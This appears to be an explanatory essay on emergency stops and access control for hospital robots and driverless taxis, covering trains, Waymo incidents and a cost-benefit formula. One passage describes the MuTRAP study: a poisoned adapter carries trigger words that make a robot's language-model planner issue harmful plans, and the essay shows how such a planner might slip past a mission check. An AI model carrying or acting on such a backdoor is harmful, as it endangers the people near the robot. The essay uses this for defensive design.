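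A system can also check whether the sound comes from a live person. *AuthGlass* (2025) describes smart glasses that first check that the wearer is speaking and then compare the voice. Telling a person from a good loudspeaker would be harder for a robot across the room than for glasses on the wearer's head.

Emergencies make it even harder to recognise a speaker, because people shout. *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020) explains that systems trained on normal speech become less accurate when the speaker shouts. The study's correction reduced the error rate by up to 13.8% in relative terms, so an error rate of 10% would fall only to about 8.6%.

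The robot must also understand the words. A voice-command system that Sanfeliu helped develop at a robotics institute in Barcelona recognised 93% to 96% of commands from ten volunteers, none of them native English speakers. If a robot misunderstands a delivery order, the operator can repeat it, but there may not be time to repeat an order to stop.

Speaker recognition could still be a useful extra check on ordinary orders. A nurse might unlock the robot with a badge and then tell it where to go, and the robot would ignore other voices when choosing its destination. This arrangement fits NIST's rule that a biometric must be used together with a physical device. Restricting stop commands to registered voices would be harmful even if speaker recognition were perfect, because the robot would ignore every visitor who shouted a warning.

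### Planted trigger words

Even when the speaker is authorised, the robot's planner may not be trustworthy. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed how someone could plant a trigger word that makes the planner produce a harmful plan. A 2026 robotics conference accepted the paper.

Many robots use a general language model on a remote server and a small add-on that adapts it to the robot's job. In this scenario, the attacker can't change the main model or the robot, but supplies the add-on's training examples or helps train it. The add-on then responds normally to ordinary orders but produces a harmful plan when an order contains the trigger.

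Al Nahian and colleagues trained add-ons for seven language models, with two triggers in each add-on. On every model, the triggers produced the harmful plan in at least 97.3% of tests, and the model behaved normally in at least 99.4% of tests without a trigger. In a household simulation, models with these add-ons completed about as many ordinary tasks as models without the triggers, so a buyer who tried out the robot would probably notice nothing.

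The team then used a physical robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When the order to serve an apple included a trigger, the arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand.

Speaker recognition can't prevent this if the operator says the word, perhaps because someone has tricked them into it. A signature on the order doesn't help either, because the planner changes the task after the operator has signed. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, warned in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one that a third party has trained.

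A mission gate should reject the plan from the demonstration, because the mission allows the robot to cut an apple and not a hand. But a compromised planner could name the apple as its target while giving the position of the hand. The mission gate would accept that plan, and the person's safety would depend on a safety gate whose sensors can detect a hand near the blade. Nobody has reported testing AuthGuard-R against such a planner.

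According to Van Wonderen, the Binghamton researchers have also built PROTEA, a system that uses a language model to check each step of a plan. It can link separate steps, so it might recognise a harmful plan that no single step reveals. But the model can also make mistakes, so it would be better used alongside a fixed list of permissions than in place of one.

### A stop outside the planner

A stop circuit wired to the motors works regardless of how the planner interprets a sentence, even if someone has planted a trigger word in that sentence. A patient who can reach the button can therefore stop the robot whether or not the language model detects the danger.

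Some people can't reach the button, such as a person trapped under the robot or a nurse holding a patient. For them, a small speech program separate from the planner could listen for a few words such as "stop" and trigger a controlled stop. It would accept any voice but could not change the robot's task. Steinberg and Gal mention separate safety programs and hardware safeguards as possible solutions, but tested neither.

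With such a program, spoken stops would no longer depend on the planner's unpredictable judgement. The program could still mishear a word in a noisy ward, so it should supplement the button. A hidden speaker could still trigger false stops, but it couldn't restart the robot or send it to another room, because both would still require an order from the operator.

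## Keeping the emergency stop open while limiting misuse

Some people will misuse a stop that anyone can trigger. Requiring a login would block many of them, but also some people in danger. Most other ways to limit misuse still let anyone press the button. They change how close someone must be to stop the robot, how long the stop lasts, or who can undo it, and each has drawbacks.

### A button for anyone and a radio for a few

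A robot can have an emergency stop button on its body that anyone can press, plus a remote stop that works only from paired devices. A hospital could hang a paired device at every nurses' station for anyone to use.

This arrangement adds a second stop to test and maintain. A visitor who sees a robot pinning someone at the far end of a corridor still has to run to it, find a paired device or shout. People can also still press the button as a prank. A cover that they must lift first, like those on some fire alarms, would deter pranksters, but it conflicts with ISO 13850's requirement that a single action trigger the stop. A buzzer that sounds after someone presses the button meets that requirement, because the robot has already stopped, but it would wake patients at night.

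### Restarting on the spot

A prankster who can stop a robot but not restart it has little control over it. After an emergency stop, only an authorised person standing beside the robot should be able to restart it, since a remote operator's cameras may not show a hand caught under the chassis. A key switch on the robot's body can confirm that the person is there.

Stopped robots have to wait for a technician to inspect them before they can restart. If the technician takes ten minutes to reach and inspect each one, a false radio signal that stops 25 robots creates more than four hours of work. Training ward staff to inspect and restart robots would shorten the wait and make false stops less disruptive, so there would be less reason to restrict access to the stop button.

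### Slowing down or pausing

A robot can respond to some signs of trouble with less than an emergency stop. It could slow down when its microphone picks up a commotion, pause with its motors still powered when a stranger shouts a warning, and make an emergency stop when someone presses the button.

Slowing down gives a lot of protection. A robot that can stop within 50 centimetres from one metre per second needs less than five centimetres at 0.3 metres per second, and has 91% less kinetic energy. For a humanoid that might fall if it lost power, a pause can be safer than an emergency stop.

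However, the software may choose too weak a response, and a slow robot can still crush a hand against a wall. The button should therefore always trigger the full emergency stop. An attacker who can only slow the robot down can also still delay it, since it would take five and a half minutes to travel a 100-metre corridor instead of less than two.

### A short stop followed by a check

When a robot can't verify a warning, it can stop first and check afterwards. Suppose it pauses for 15 seconds to scan the area and ask aloud whether anyone needs help. With 20 false warnings a day, it would lose five minutes. If each warning instead triggered an emergency stop and a ten-minute wait for a technician, the robot would lose more than three hours.

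The danger is that the robot resumes too soon. A person pinned underneath may be unable to repeat the warning, so silence doesn't show that moving is safe. The robot should continue only if its sensors show a clear path. Otherwise, it should call for someone to look.

If the warnings keep coming, perhaps from a hidden speaker, the robot should alert a member of staff instead of ignoring them.

Such alerts also take up people's time. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

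### Logs and penalties

A log of when, where and how each stop began helps an owner tell misuse from bad design. If one robot's button causes most of the false stops, people may be knocking it by accident. A camera would help identify a prankster, but in a hospital it would also record patients.

Penalties can deter honest people as well as pranksters. If a notice threatening a fine makes one in 20 people with a genuine reason to stop the robot hesitate for too long, it does as much harm as a login that wrongly refuses one in 20. The notice should make clear that the fine is only for deliberate misuse and that nobody will get into trouble for an honest mistake.

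### Emergency access with a later review

Firefighters who find a robot blocking a doorway need break-glass access, with a review afterwards. The owner could let them move the robot at walking pace for ten minutes, without access to its recordings or settings. They could unlock this limited control with a key kept with the building's other fire service keys.

A thief with a copy of the key could also move the robot, but only slowly and briefly. Stronger checks are possible. For example, *Cryptographic Verification Method for an Emergency Vehicle to Non-Emergency Vehicle Communication* proposes that cars verify by radio that an emergency vehicle is genuine before they make way for it. This would stop cars from yielding to fake ambulances, but they might also fail to yield to a real one with a broken radio. Reviewing access afterwards makes more sense than a stricter check beforehand when a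 refusal could lead to a death and a wrongly granted request causes only a short disruption.

### The passenger emergency brake

Trains combine several of these ideas. Anyone on board can raise an alarm, but the driver can sometimes delay the stop. The European Union (2025) sets out how this works in its technical rules for locomotives and passenger trains:

| Situation | What the alarm does | What the driver can do |
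|---|---|---|
| The train is at a platform or just leaving it | Applies the brakes immediately | Cancel the braking only once the train has stopped |
| The train is anywhere else | Alerts the driver, then applies the brakes after 9 to 11 seconds if the driver hasn't responded | Acknowledge the alarm and keep going, or override the braking at any time |
| The alarm system is faulty or staff have switched it off | Applies the brakes directly | See a permanent warning in the cab |

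The platform rule protects people such as a passenger whose coat is caught in a door. A train accelerating at 0.8 metres per second squared would drag them 40 metres in ten seconds, so waiting for the driver would be too dangerous. The rule applies from when the doors lock until part of the train has left the platform.

Once a train has left the platform, stopping it immediately may be worse than stopping it later. Railway News' *Europe’s Smart Rail Alarms* gives the example of a passenger who raises the alarm about smoke just as the train enters a three-kilometre tunnel at 160 kilometres an hour. If the driver acknowledges the alarm and maintains speed, the train leaves the tunnel in a little over a minute, and firefighters can reach it more easily.

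If the driver has collapsed, nobody acknowledges the passenger's alarm and the train brakes, because the driver can delay the stop only by taking action.

Passenger alarms on trains must be clearly visible in every compartment and entrance area, though not in toilets or the gangways between carriages. Passengers can't cancel an alarm, but they can tell when the driver has acknowledged it. If the driver is the only member of staff on board, the driver can also talk to whoever raised it. Only the crew can reset the alarm, and only authorised staff can switch the system off.

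A false alarm on the open line may therefore lead only to a short conversation, while one at a platform still stops the train. The weakness is that a driver used to false alarms might misjudge a real one, acknowledge it and carry on.

On driverless trains, someone else has to make that judgement. iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, a summary of the alarm standard for urban railways, lists a voice link from passengers to either the driver or a control centre. A remote operator could make the same judgement for a delivery robot on a level crossing, and let it reach the other side before it stops.

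The ten-second delay would be far too long for someone beside the robot. At one metre per second, the robot would travel ten metres before it began to brake. A button on the robot's body should stop it immediately, like the alarm at a platform, while a stop request from farther away could go to the operator first.

### What a driverless taxi's passengers can do

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the test rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a passenger in a driverless car as someone with no role in operating it. Passengers may summon a car and choose a destination but not drive or monitor it. The company must provide a two-way link to remote staff in case a failure endangers anyone.

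Passengers of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, can also use the car's screen or the app to ask it to pull over. Looking for a place to stop is usually safer than braking in a traffic lane, but it relies on the driving software, which may itself be at fault. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade along Highway 101 near San Francisco entered a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

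A stop button independent of the driving software would give passengers more protection. It would need to brake the car gradually and turn on the hazard lights, because a sudden stop on a motorway could cause a crash. A driverless taxi could also use the railway's time limit and pull over by itself if remote staff didn't answer a passenger's alarm within ten seconds.

### What remote staff can do

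The California rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, suggests a new goal or tells it to come to a stable stop, but doesn't drive. Waymo says in *Advice not control* (2026) that its staff are remote assistants. They must hold driving licences and pass background checks and drug tests, which is more than most robot makers require of the people who supervise their machines.

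In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. But if 500 cars got stuck together and each needed three minutes of attention, 70 assistants would need more than 20 minutes to help them all.

Large numbers of Waymos have got stuck together in San Francisco. According to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), they couldn't get through junctions where the traffic lights were out during a power cut in December 2025. The city's mayor wrote that Waymos also blocked key streets after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games.

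Remote staff can also use a stop against the passengers. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) reports that a Waymo waited in a car park for police after its teenage passengers allegedly drank and fired water-bead guns on board. A company with this power needs a clear policy on when to use it, because staff could mistake a medical emergency for drunkenness.

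### What police and firefighters can do

A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can delay an ambulance. After an explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews and drive it away, according to *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026). Futurism reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were having to move stuck cars themselves.

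Emergency workers can reach Waymo through a hotline or a QR code on the car's windows. According to Smart Cities Dive, staff can then confirm that the car won't move and explain how to take manual control. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer using the code at the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, where a bystander was pleading with the car to go. The officer got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds after scanning the code. He needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

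That is quick for a call to a company's support staff, but slow for someone who is bleeding. California adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. For commercial driverless cars weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the following from 1 July 2026:

- Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials phone or use a voice link on the car.
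- Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- After an official declares an area off limits, the company must order its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.
- If a car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the car, and the company must train them.

The 30-second limit covers only the time to answer. In Austin, the officer spent longer than that switching off the automation and moving the car. An override on the car could save time and would still work if the phone network failed. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists access to override systems among the requirements, but the rule on overrides applies only if a car has one. It also names police and firefighters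 but not paramedics, who may be first to arrive.

An order to clear an area can affect hundreds of cars, so a forged one could cause wide disruption. The underlying law, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), allows officials to send these orders by "commonly available communication methods". Companies have 30 business days to set up the arrangement with each official who wants to use it, and during that time they could agree on a code or a number to call back. A two-minute deadline leaves time for such a check, but someone pressing an emergency stop can't wait for one.

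Texas is also introducing rules, including licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers and demanded a solution from the cars' makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). San Diego's council called for more robotaxi safeguards in September (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

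### Stopping a car by standing in front of it

Anyone can stop a driverless car without a button or a radio by standing in front of it, because the car won't drive into a person. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet also stopped the car. In 2024 two men there blocked a Waymo by standing in front of it and asked the woman inside for her phone number.

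These are false stops, but a login can't prevent them because the car has to brake for every pedestrian. A car that drove at people it classified as attackers would eventually hit someone who was only crossing the road. It is better to make the stop shorter and less dangerous for the passenger.

Passengers still can't always get a driverless car to respond in an emergency. In May 2026, Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of an immobilised Waymo in San Francisco when two vandals attacked it and shattered the windscreen. Barmann reports that for about ten minutes Watson couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

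Giving passengers control of the horn would do little harm beyond making some noise. Letting them order the car forward would be much riskier, because a frightened passenger might run someone over. Remote staff could instead look for a clear way out, perhaps by reversing slowly, and call the police.

Watson also tried to get the car's video of the attack, but Waymo refused to release it. According to Barmann, the police couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. A recording can't do much to deter attackers if the company alone decides whether anyone uses it. But in 2025 San Francisco police did arrest a man over four incidents of alleged vandalism to Waymos, and he faced felony charges.

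### When a check is worth having

A rough calculation can help an owner decide whether to add a check, such as a login or an authentication code, to an emergency stop. Suppose people trigger *g* genuine stops and *f* false ones a year. The check wrongly refuses a share *r* of the genuine stops, and each refusal does harm *L*. It blocks a share *b* of the false stops, each of which would have cost *C*. The check is worth having only if

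*f* × *b* × *C* > *g* × *r* × *L*.

The left side is the yearly saving from blocking false stops, and the right side is the yearly harm from refusing genuine ones. Here are two examples with invented numbers:

| | Delivery robot | Railway radio |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine stops a year (*g*) | 2 | 5 |
| Share of genuine stops refused (*r*) | 5% | 1% |
| Harm from each refusal (*L*) | $500,000 | $10 million |
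| False stops a year (*f*) | 20 | 10 |
| Share of false stops blocked (*b*) | 90% | 95% |
| Cost of each false stop (*C*) | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly saving | $18,000 | $950,000 |
| Yearly harm | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Result | Leave the stop open | Add the check |

The check does more good than harm on the railway but not on the robot, even though a refused stop does 20 times as much harm on the railway. The main reason is *r*, the share of genuine stops that the check refuses. The break-even values of *r* are similar, at 1.8% for the robot and 1.9% for the railway, but the robot's check refuses 5% of genuine stops and the railway's only 1%.

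A PIN that a frightened visitor has to enter could easily block 5% or more of legitimate attempts to stop the robot. A paired device on the wall sends its code automatically, so it might block fewer than 1%. At 1%, the check on the delivery robot would cause $10,000 of harm a year and save $18,000. Authentication can therefore be justified on this robot's radio stop but not on its button.

The calculation can also support leaving authentication codes off emergency stops, as the European train control system does. False stops should be rarer in that system because the train and the control centre authenticate each other first. With one false stop a year instead of ten, the check in the railway example would save only $95,000 and still cause $500,000 of harm.

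### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the price of the check and the time it takes. A login that accepts everyone after four seconds has an *r* of zero, but the stop may still come too late. The formula also holds the number of false stops constant, although publicity about an open radio signal could attract imitators, and attackers who can no longer forge a stop may jam the radio instead.

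Average figures also don't show who gets hurt. In the delivery robot example, the check would block 18 false stops a year and refuse a genuine one about once every ten years. The owner would notice the smoother service but might never see the injury, and most of the harm would fall on the patient under the robot. This is a reason not to let the owner decide alone.

Finally, *r* is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a check refuses fewer than 1.8% of genuine stops, a tester would need about 165 trials with no refusals. The trials would also have to be realistic, with people who are startled, wearing gloves or unfamiliar with the robot. If an owner can't run such trials, it is safer to leave the stop open.

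### Who may do what

For a hospital delivery robot, a reasonable division of powers might look like this. The last column covers restarts after an emergency stop, not after a pause.

| Who | Start a job | Steer | Reconfigure | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | No | No | No | Yes, with the button or any paired stop device; a shout causes a pause | No |
| Ward staff (operators) | Yes, for permitted deliveries | Slowly in an emergency, with a later review | No | Yes | Yes, if trained and beside the robot |
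| Maintenance technician | Test runs only | Yes, from a handheld control beside the robot | Yes, within the technician's role | Yes | Yes, after an inspection on the spot |
| Hospital's robot administrator | Only if also an operator | Only if also an operator | Yes, including users and permissions | Yes | Only if trained and beside the robot |
| Maker's remote staff | No | Only with the hospital's consent and for a limited time | Only updates and repairs the hospital has approved | Yes, through an authenticated link | No |
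| Police, firefighters and paramedics | No | Slowly, to clear the way, with a later review | No | Yes | Only to move the robot out of the way |
| Planner (the AI model) | No, it only proposes actions within a signed mission | Only through actions that pass the mission and safety checks | No | Yes | No |
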